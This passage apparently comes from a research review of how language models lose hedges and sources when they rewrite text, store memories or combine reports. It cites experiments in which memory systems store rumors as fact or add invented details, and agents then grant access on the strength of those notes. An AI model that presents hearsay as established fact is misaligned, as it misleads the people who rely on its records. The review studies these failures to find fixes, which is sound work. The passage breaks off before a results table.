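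Repeated rewriting can change facts much more than tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who had been fined because slabs from his vehicle wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. When each round went through two to four other languages and several models, only 5% to 8% of the factual statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Rephrasing in English lost facts more steadily, and the loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current models would probably do better.

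More restrictive prompts and a low temperature both preserved more facts. At a temperature near zero, the Llama model lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then almost none. But this stability does not restore a hedge lost in the first round, and Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made such early losses more common.

Uncertainty can also disappear without any rewriting when one agent passes work to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may have several plausible hypotheses but have to pass on a single answer, search query or field. The next agent then treats that choice as settled.

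### How a remark becomes a stored fact

Many AI assistants have a long-term memory that works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads a conversation and picks out what may be useful later.
2. It rewrites each item as a short fact that makes sense on its own.
3. The system merges the new facts with those it already holds.
4. In a later session, a search retrieves the facts that seem relevant and adds them to the assistant's prompt.

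The rewriting in step 2 can remove both the hedge and the source. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave the memory product mem0 the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which presents the rumor as fact and adds a date that was not in the original sentence.

To see how common such losses are, Kwon classified the errors in stored notes that would mislead a later reader. In notes from conversations that contained hearsay, 11 of the 20 misleading notes (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. In notes from business emails at the energy company Enron, only 2 of the 29 misleading notes (7%) had lost any of these. Most of the misleading email notes contained claims that the model had invented or inferred. In one, the model wrote that Lynn worked with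 Steve in logistics, when the email's sender had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report.

The 55% and 7% are shares of the misleading notes, though Kwon's later paper on labelled memory fields wrongly describes them as shares of all notes. The 20 misleading notes seem to come from a set of 44, in which case about a quarter of all notes from hearsay no longer showed that the claim was hearsay. That figure applies only to conversations Kwon constructed to contain hearsay. Kwon also labelled the notes alone, and on a second pass gave the same label to just 28 of 40. The contrast between the two settings is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

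Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in a larger test, reported in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of conversations, each pair around one claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. In one conversation the user states the claim, while in the other it comes only from a source such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never accepts it. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory products.

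In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some of the unaccepted claims as if they had a better source. In the remaining combination, it stored none of them. On average, the models omitted 74% of the unaccepted claims, stored 18% with too much authority and stored 8% without changing their standing. Roughly two-thirds of the claims they stored therefore had too much authority.

When Zhan and colleagues required the models to store the claim, the share stored with too much authority rose to 56%, which suggests that omissions had hidden much of the problem. The share fell to 10% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim. The models still stored about as many claims. Similar instructions helped less in the rewriting tests, perhaps because they were less specific about what to keep. However, a model judged the results,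 and Zhan and colleagues themselves wrote the claims into the conversations.

### Remarks that go out of date

A stored remark can cause harm even if it was true at first. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an administrator, followed by unrelated talk. Alice later loses that role and can only view files. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, processed the conversations, and an agent then used the stored facts to decide access requests.

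When the conversation included the correction, mem0 and LangMem both updated their record, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both kept an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted to admin. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

Rewriting explains only part of this failure. The memory system never saw the change, so even a word-for-word transcript would have been out of date. But the stored fact gave no indication of its age, and a dated note that someone had mentioned Alice's role in passing would have given the agent a reason to check. The test used only four conversations per condition and one agent model, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often.

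### Confident wording and named sources

Kwon also tested whether an agent's response to a stored claim depends on how certain the claim sounds and whom it names as the source. Every version of the prompt falsely said that Alice was an administrator. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the stored claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
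|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "A user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| From the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests Kwon chose, so it is not five separate measurements of how trusting the models are. Comparing rows is more useful. Hedges sharply reduced wrong decisions, while naming a user as the source made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents were not simply lenient, since all three models Kwon tested refused every legitimate request when a confident note understated Alice's access.

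Confident wording seems to have mattered more than the named source, but Kwon goes somewhat too far in concluding that agents respond to confidence and not to the source. An agent that trusts a "system of record" is behaving sensibly, because it ought to trust that source. The evidence that agents ignore sources comes mainly from comparing a flat statement with one attributed to a user, and one of the five models did treat those differently.

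"Reportedly" was the least effective hedge. Four of the five models granted as many requests with it as with a flat statement. Kwon then read the explanations that three models gave for granting access. GPT-4o mini and Llama did not mention the doubt in any of 19 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 and granted access anyway. The next model may therefore disregard a hedge even when memory preserves it. Stronger models may do better, since GPT-5.4 granted only 5% of requests when the doubt came from hearsay.

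Adding a warning to a confident note had mixed results. In another version of the access test, a warning that the record had never been verified reduced wrong decisions from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Telling the agent not to trust the record prevented the errors, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the record was right.

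Two other changes helped more. Kwon told the model that writes the memory to preserve the speaker's doubt, which cut wrong decisions based on hearsay from 45% to 10%. The model still recorded firm statements as firm, so the agent could act on them. Kwon also gave the agent a staff directory to compare with its memory. Three models then made the correct decision every time without referring anything to a person. The directory was always right, unlike real directories, but the result supports the rule that no important decision should depend on a single remembered statement.

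Labels that specify what a memory may be used for seem to work better than a general warning. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a claim whose source did not authorize them to act on it. The models acted on it in 50% of cases when the memory stated only the claim, and in 41% when the text also described the source. With a separate label for the claim's authority, the rate fell to 6%, and the models completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks. The label contains more information than the source description, so the difference may not be due only to using a label instead of prose. The labels in this test were always correct, but when a model assigned them automatically, unauthorized actions still fell from 59 in 350 to none.

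### Labelled fields

Kwon tested whether the layout of a note affects how well its source and certainty survive compression. The proposed record has four fields. An invented example would be:

- Claim: The Lisbon office will close.
- Source: a colleague at lunch
- Certainty: rumor
- As of: 3 March

The usual alternative is a bracketed aside, as in "The Lisbon office will close (per a colleague at lunch; rumor)". Kwon wrote 60 claims in both forms, with the same claim, source and certainty in each, but did not test the date field.

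A model had to compress each note, together with seven unrelated ones, into a single memory of 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. A second run of the model, given only that memory, classified the claim as an established fact, a qualified claim or absent. Kwon ran each combination three times, which gave 360 results for each form and model.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku, 60 new claims |
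|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification survived, labelled fields (%) | 30.3 | 56.1 | 28.6 |
| Qualification survived, bracketed aside (%) | 14.4 | 40.8 | 13.1 |
| Difference (percentage points) | 15.8 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Claims that favoured fields | 37 | 30 | 38 |
| Claims that favoured brackets | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The last column comes from a preregistered replication, for which Kwon published the new claims, the prediction and the rule for judging success before running the test. Preregistration matters here because Kwon wrote 50 of the original 60 claims after seeing the result of an earlier version, in which ten claims, all about office work, showed a difference of only 3.7 points that could have been chance. The replication makes it unlikely that the larger effect came from choosing convenient examples.

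With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts but only 11% of the labelled ones. It dropped about half of each kind. Labels therefore helped mainly by keeping doubtful claims from being stored as facts, although with the 12-word limit they also kept some claims from being dropped.

Even with labels, Haiku lost most qualifications and Sonnet lost over 40%. The length limits were very tight, and Kwon reports that labels made little difference when the limits were looser. A system could probably avoid much of the loss by compressing only the claim and copying the other fields unchanged. In a pilot with ten notes, the stored memory also had to use the four fields, and all four survived every time.

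### Which part of the format helps

A labelled record differs from a bracketed aside in several ways, so Kwon tested intermediate versions of the same notes. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the share of qualifications that survived.

| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed version | +0.8 | −10.3 |
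| Remove the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| After removing the brackets, use full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Replace the brackets with separate, unlabelled lines | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Add labels to those lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |

Labels helped both Haiku and Sonnet, while extra length helped neither. Extra length appeared to hurt Sonnet, but this is doubtful because a word-matching program that scored the same memories found a change in the opposite direction. Full sentences helped Haiku a great deal and Sonnet hardly at all, so testing only one model would have given the wrong explanation for the other.

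The table also shows a gain from replacing brackets with full sentences, such as "This came from a colleague. It is a rumor." The total gain was about 19 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet, compared with about 16 and 15 for labelled fields. Kwon could not detect a difference between the two formats. The main lesson is to state the source and certainty plainly instead of putting them in an aside.

Labelled fields did worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan said Berlin. The record had room for only one source, so Kwon had to fit both into it. Across seven claims of this kind, labels had almost no benefit on Sonnet. A record could instead have a separate entry for each source, but Kwon did not test this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence in AI agents, also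 recommends tracking whether a memory conflicts with others and whether it is still valid.

The evidence for labelled fields is limited. Kwon wrote all the claims and unrelated notes, and real notes are rarely so neatly matched. The models that compressed the notes and judged the results were all Claude models. Kwon alone checked the judge, labelling 50 of the memories by hand and agreeing with it on 86%, but Kwon knew the hypothesis. The word-matching program confirmed that labelled fields beat brackets on both models. It could not confirm the separate effect of labels, because it does not recognize a label such as "Certainty: rumor". A test by another group with models from several companies would be more useful than further checks on the same data.

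### Checking records with a program

Fixed fields also make some errors easy to detect without a language model. Kwon's program compares a record with its source according to three rules:

- If the source hedges the claim, the certainty field may not say "asserted".
- If the source names a speaker, the source field may not be empty.
- If the source gives a date, the date field may not be empty.

Labels make the stored record easier to check, because a record with missing fields fails automatically. But they don't make it easier for the program to recognize hedges and speakers in the source, which is ordinary prose. The rules also don't check whether a field is correct, so a record that names the wrong speaker would pass, as would one that marks a wild rumor as merely "hedged".

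The word lists in Kwon's FACTWASH program found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions in sentences that other researchers had annotated. Hedges are harder to list than negations because English has many more ways to express doubt than to say "not". Kwon added 40 terms to catch unusual phrasings, which raised detection from 25% to 92% on the examples that had prompted the additions, but detection was only 14% on new examples.

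A language model can fill part of this gap if it is asked a narrow question. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 79% of hedges when it had to say whether a single sentence contained one and quote the words that showed it, while the word list found 62% of the same set. The model did badly on the broader question of whether a stored note would mislead a later reader, catching only 6 of 20 misleading notes. It often explained that the core fact had survived, which was true but did not answer the question.

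FACTWASH can also compare successive versions of a memory and identify the rewrite that removed a hedge. This would be useful for long chains of rewrites, but Kwon tried it on only three chains. In one, the paraphrases moved so far from the original wording that the program could no longer match the sentences. It correctly reported them as uncheckable instead of passing them, but it could not identify where the hedge was lost. About a quarter of the program's flags on notes from hearsay were wrong, as were about two-thirds of its flags on notes from business email, so it is better suited to selecting notes for review than to blocking them.

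### Keeping the original evidence

A system can also keep the original text and let the agent return to it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists several systems that keep raw conversations or links to them, and one, Mastra, that overwrites its log and keeps no record of sources after condensing it. It is hard to decide when an agent should look at the original, since reading everything each time would defeat the purpose of a summary.

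*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that answers from summaries by default and opens the full log only when a separate component judges the summary insufficient. On a benchmark of questions about long conversations, it answered 85.1% correctly, compared with 87.3% when it always used the full log, and it read 54% less text. For ordinary questions, that reduction is worth the small loss of accuracy. But the design is better suited to recovering missing details than missing uncertainty. A summary that reads "Alice is an admin" looks sufficient, so the component may not open the log, where the statement is qualified with "rumor has it".

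*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores word-for-word excerpts separately from the claims a model derives from them. Every claim must point to at least one excerpt, and the system retrieves the two together so that the answering model can see the original wording. On a benchmark of 400 questions about very long conversations, the system scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best alternative. On questions that involved contradictions, it scored 32.3 against 20.6. The system also searches its memory in a new way, so it is unclear how much the stored excerpts contributed to these gains. As with the claim-anchored summaries of news articles, a claim can point to a real excerpt that does not support it.

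In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) use later events to decide when to bring back old evidence. Their agent carries a short summary of its current understanding, which lists facts separately from hypotheses. A separate archive keeps all of the agent's actions and observations. Each entry in the summary can link to the observations behind it.

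Suppose a coding agent inspects a file at step 6, concludes that a certain setting causes a bug, and changes it. The observation then leaves the agent's prompt but stays in the archive. If a test fails at step 24, a program follows the links from the completed work and puts the observation back into the prompt. The agent can then reconsider its diagnosis using what it originally saw, not just its conclusion.

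Zheng and colleagues tested this on 150 software repair tasks with a DeepSeek model, running each version three times. A version that could recover only the evidence linked to current work solved 80.0% of tasks. A version that could also recover evidence from completed work solved 86.9%, using almost the same amount of text and time. The improvement was statistically significant in each of the three runs. The recovered observations were 18 steps old on average, so a system that kept only recent history would have lost most of them.

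This is good evidence that an agent benefits from being able to revisit the basis for its conclusions. It is weaker evidence about hedges, because Zheng and colleagues measured whether tasks were solved, not whether the summaries preserved uncertainty. A software agent can also learn from a failed test that something is wrong, while an assistant that remembers a rumor as a fact may never get such a signal. A certainty field could provide one if the system opened the original whenever an agent was about to act on a claim marked "rumor" or "unverified", but none of these studies tested that combination.

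## Calibration of a summary and of combined sources

Comparing a summary with its source can show that the summary lost a hedge, but not how far the loss moves a reader's beliefs from the facts. To measure that, we have to assume how probable the reader considers each claim after reading the text, then check which claims were true.

### Scoring a reader's beliefs

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and an outcome. If a reader gives a claim probability p, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, then

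Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and complete certainty in a false claim scores 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) instead groups claims by the probability that the reader gave them, and compares this with the share of each group that proved true:

ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share true − average probability|

Suppose a source marks 100 claims "probably", which a reader takes to mean a 70% chance of being true, and 70 of the claims are true. A summary keeps the hedge on 60 claims and states the other 40 flatly, so the reader gives those 40 a 95% chance of being true. If the model dropped hedges at random, 70% of the claims in each group are true.

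| Text | Average Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.210 | 0 |
| The 40 flat claims | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725 | 0.25 |
| Whole summary | 0.6 × 0.210 + 0.4 × 0.2725 = 0.235 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |

The Brier score rises only slightly because most of it was unavoidable. Even a perfectly calibrated reader averages 0.210 on claims with a 70% chance of being true.

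The result would differ if the model dropped hedges mostly from true claims. If 38 of the 40 unhedged claims and 32 of the 60 hedged ones were true, the Brier score would improve to 0.185, although the ECE would still be 0.10. But the model would need to distinguish true claims from false ones, and Belem and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's belief in a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty.

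Calibration also depends on the reader. Someone who takes "probably" to mean 60% would have an ECE of 0.10 after reading the source itself.

### When the source is overconfident

A faithful summary of an overconfident source is badly calibrated. For example, a source might state 100 claims flatly when only 70 are true. If a flat statement counts as 95% confidence and "probably" as 70%, a faithful summary has a Brier score of 0.2725 and an ECE of 0.25. Adding "probably" to every claim would lower these to 0.210 and zero, but it would misreport the source's confidence in every claim.

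Correcting the source works here only because we know that 70 of the claims are true. A model that summarizes one new paper has no such record of how often the paper's authors are right. A silent correction can also overshoot, because a reader who knows that the source exaggerates may already treat its flat statements as 70% likely, and would lower that further on seeing "probably".

A model may also use an answer that it can recognize as wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested in separate trials whether twelve models could check a proposed answer to a problem and whether they used it. On one kind of logic problem, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. This suggests that a model could recognize an exaggerated claim when asked about it and still repeat it in a summary, although the trials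 did not test summarization.

It therefore seems better to ask for the assessment separately and show it in its own comment, such as "Summarizer's comment: the trial had 40 patients and no placebo group." A system that stores the summary should keep the comment in a separate field, or a later step might treat it as doubt expressed in the source or apply the same correction twice.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

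One way to judge how well a text conveys certainty is to check its readers' predictions. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Earlier work had applied the term only to single claims. In the paper's example, a doctor reads a model-written clinical note and has to decide which disease the patient has. If the note gives condition A with 60% confidence and mentions B and C as possibilities, the doctor can divide their belief among the three.

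Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two steps:

1. The model wrote many answers to the same open-ended question. Another model merged them into one paragraph and stated each claim with a confidence that reflected how often it appeared. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs.
2. Llama wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

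Because the reward is logarithmic, confident errors reduce it sharply. The model's reward is −0.22 if a reader gives the correct answer an 80% chance, but −2.30 if the reader gives it 10%.

Readers of the trained model's text made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a version trained only to be correct, and their answers were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on scientific ones. The trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was also comparable to that of GPT-4-based methods, although those methods got far more facts right. However, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the forecasts probably depended more on the text than they would in ordinary use.

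A model can have a low ECE without helping readers tell its correct claims from its incorrect ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time would have an ECE of zero if it attached "60%" to every claim. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that their model used a wide range of confidence levels.

Their standard rewards a summary for being true rather than for matching its source. A summarizer trained in this way could learn to tone down an overconfident paper without noting the change. To measure fidelity to the source instead, researchers could give the source to one group of readers and the summary to another, and ask both groups to forecast the same outcomes. If the summary were faithful, both groups would make the same forecasts, whether or not those forecasts were right.

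### A model's own confidence

A hedge in a summary can express either of two doubts. If a model's summary of a trial says "the drug may prevent migraine", the researchers may be unsure whether the drug works, or the model may be uncertain about what they found. Most research on how models hedge concerns a model's uncertainty about its own answers.

Researchers often estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times. If 8 of 10 sampled answers are consistent with a claim, the estimated confidence is 0.8. This measures how stable the answer is, not whether it is correct. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* compares this estimate with how certain the wording sounds. If a model's confidence is 0.5 but its wording suggests 0.95, the gap is 0.45 and the claim scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

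With ordinary prompts, three open models averaged scores of 0.52 or 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected if a model's wording had no relation to its confidence. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training the models on their own answers, with hedges added to match their confidence, raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedges were part of the sentence. These hedges included "possible" for 40–55% confidence and "very likely" for 80–90%. The largest model's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points after this training.

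Some of the new answers were faithful but confusing. One trained model, when asked who directed a film, replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley was the model's best guess, stated with appropriately low confidence, but most readers would think the model was denying that he directed the film.

A model might also use hedges consistently but give them different meanings than people do. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. A hedge's average on one set predicted the model's confidence with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on similar questions and 0.12 to 0.29 on other sets. Different hedges also had similar averages, so the choice of hedge often conveyed little about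 the model's confidence.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but this consistency came largely from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can learn something from whether such a model hedges a sentence, but may not learn more from whether it chose "possibly" or "probably".

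*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wording with the correctness of their answers. On a hard set of factual questions, telling GPT-5 mini to hedge if unsure lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.48 to 0.34. The same instruction helped gpt-oss-120b much less, lowering its ECE from 0.66 to 0.63. Training on hedged answers also improved calibration in a smaller Qwen model.

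Tao and colleagues trained a small program to turn words into probabilities, using crowd workers' ratings of how confident sentences sounded. They discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings that had passed their first quality check, mainly because these were too far from the most reliable workers' average. The resulting test is cleaner, but it hides much of readers' disagreement about what a hedge means.

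### Putting given probabilities into words

Describing a forecast from another program is closer to summarizing, because the uncertainty comes from the input. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 simulated sets of predictions about events such as floods. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a model uses stronger phrases with larger numbers and lower when it leaves phrases unused.

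GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty. The next best model for likelihood scored 0.78, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Giving the models the exact summary figures did not improve their scores, so they seem to have trouble choosing words rather than calculating from raw predictions. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, compared with the meanings experts assign to likelihood phrases, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01 on average.

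The low uncertainty scores probably make the problem look worse than it is. Even the most spread-out predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model had little reason to call any of them "highly uncertain". A model that used only moderate phrases scored lower for not using the extreme ones. Measuring uncertainty by variance instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

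### Counting one report several times

A summary of several documents can be faithful to each and still mislead if they all repeat one source. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It multiplies the prior odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a rumored merger has prior odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, and a news report about it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two other outlets then copy the report.

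- One report: 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, so the probability is 0.75 / 1.75 = 43%.
- Three reports, if independent: 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, so the probability is 6.75 / 7.75 = 87%.

The copies add no evidence, so the correct probability is 43%. "Three outlets report a merger" is an accurate summary, but a reader who assumes the outlets checked the story independently would calculate 87%.

Real reports are often neither copies of one another nor fully independent. For example, two journalists may interview the same official and notice different things. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact weight such reports should get when each one is right 65% of the time. The last column applies their weights to a claim that starts at a 50% probability.

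| Correlation between the reports' accuracy | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues then gave models six reports from two sources and the exact rules that generated the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always gave the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three copies from one source as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability.

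An instruction to count each source only once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, the same instruction led Opus and Sol to discard good evidence, and their typical error rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. Ordinary documents don't state how their errors are correlated. When the researchers replaced the exact figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched the correct answer in 319 of 998 cases, down from all 998.

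Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet. The sample was incomplete, so the true share is probably higher. The paper also tested whether copies persuade language models, using false claims about invented people. The table shows the percentage of these claims that each model accepted as true.

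| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

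The two small models accepted far more claims when reports were copied, and the note about the shared source had little effect. Both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims from a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the notes, but without one it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Newer models may do better.

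The effect of wording is a particular problem when a system summarizes articles one at a time before combining them, because it can turn three identical reprints into three differently worded reports that look more independent than the originals. The usual software for finding copies also misses reworded articles. Metales and colleagues' detector found 92% of reprints with ordinary newspaper edits, but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A system should therefore record which articles share an origin before it rewrites any of them.

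Removing copies before a model judges the evidence can make it accept far fewer false claims. In a test with real articles that contained inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when it saw every report. When it saw only one report from each detected group of copies or rewrites, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewriting. The filter also made models reject some true claims. Its method for recognizing rewrites worked well on text from language models but found only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source, so the filter would still treat much ordinary reuse as independent.

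### When sources disagree

Merging documents can also hide disagreement. Suppose one hospital tells patients that they can drive four weeks after an operation and another says eight. A summary that says "after about six weeks" matches neither. "You may be able to drive after four weeks" is not much better, because it makes two confident sources that disagree look like one uncertain source. Averaging probabilities causes a similar problem. If one expert says 10% and another says 90%, the average is 50%, which looks like ignorance.

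Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, found that handbooks for transplant patients from different institutions often disagree on the same patient's question. Better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates had suggested. A system that retrieves only one handbook can give a faithful answer without indicating that another hospital would answer differently.

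*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics gave directly opposing views on at least one aspect. Some models, including GPT-5, could represent such disagreement reasonably well when they merged the reviews while writing, but others did much worse.

An alternative is to merge the critics' opinions before a model writes the summary. A model first extracts each critic's view of aspects such as the plot and the acting. A program then finds the overall description that differs least from all the critics' views, and a model puts it into words. This method gave more consistent results across models.

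However, choosing the closest overall description can lose disagreement. Suppose seven critics praise the acting and three criticize it. If the program adds up the differences between each description and the reviews, it will choose "good acting", which conflicts with only three critics, and omit the minority view. Reporting that seven of ten critics praised the acting would be more faithful than calling it either good or bad.

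Some direct evidence suggests that models underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized public opinions. For two questions, each model summarized 1,000 opinions, and a trained scorer rated from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each one. People who believed that most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores than other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. When software identified unusual opinions instead, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

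These gaps are fairly small, and the scorer's results matched human judgments only moderately well. A short summary also cannot give every rare opinion as much space as a common one, so even a faithful summary may show some gap. More worryingly, people who saw themselves as a minority often used phrases such as "I'm not sure". If models are more likely to include confident statements, a summary could make a divided public look more united and more certain than it is.

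Several proposed remedies process each document separately before merging the results. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) describes a system that extracts key points from every document, selects a varied set, and then writes the summary. The system covered the sources better than a single prompt did. *MODS* (2025) uses a separate model for each document and a moderator that collects their answers in an outline. Guan's system for news articles also extracts claims before writing, and it reported both sides of known conflicts much more often than direct summaries did.

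A summary that covers every view should also show how much weight each deserves. If nine large trials find that a drug works and one small trial does not, giving each side one sentence suggests that the evidence is evenly divided. The summary should state how many trials support each side, how large they were and whether any of them used the same patients.

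## Effects on decisions

A summary that drops a hedge does practical harm only if it makes a reader more confident of the claim, the reader acts differently as a result, and the new action turns out worse than the old one would have. Most research on lost hedges measures only the change in the text. Other studies test how wording affects beliefs and choices, but usually with text that isn't a summary. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how people might adopt a belief from a model and then act on it, but it offers illustrative cases and no experiment.

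A stronger belief does not always lead to a different action. Suppose a doctor takes "possible pneumonia" to mean a 30% chance of pneumonia and "pneumonia" to mean 95%. Without the option of another test, the doctor should treat the patient if the probability is above

harm of needless treatment / (harm of needless treatment + benefit of needed treatment)

If a drug does 4 units of good when the patient has pneumonia and 1 unit of harm otherwise, treating does more good than harm on average when the probability of pneumonia is above 20%. The doctor should then treat whether the summary says "possible pneumonia" or just "pneumonia". If a riskier drug does 2 units of good or 3 of harm, the threshold is 60%, and losing the word "possible" changes the decision from not treating to treating.

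### A model that reads financial documents

The most direct test of how compression affects decisions used language models as the decision-makers. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 management discussions of company results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. A model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

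Another model then read either the original or the bullet points. From that text alone, it estimated the probability that the company's stock would lose more than 5% in the next quarter (bearish), gain more than 5% (bullish) or do something in between (neutral). Lee and colleagues averaged three runs for each text and counted the most probable outcome as the decision. They used two measures to compare the decisions:

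- The decision flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision from the original.
- Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Here is an invented example:

| Text | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
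| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Neutral |
| Summary | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Bullish |

TVD = ½ × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25) = 0.25

The decision flips in this case. If the probabilities had instead moved from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the TVD would also be 0.25, but the decision would still be bullish.

The next table shows the average results for two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

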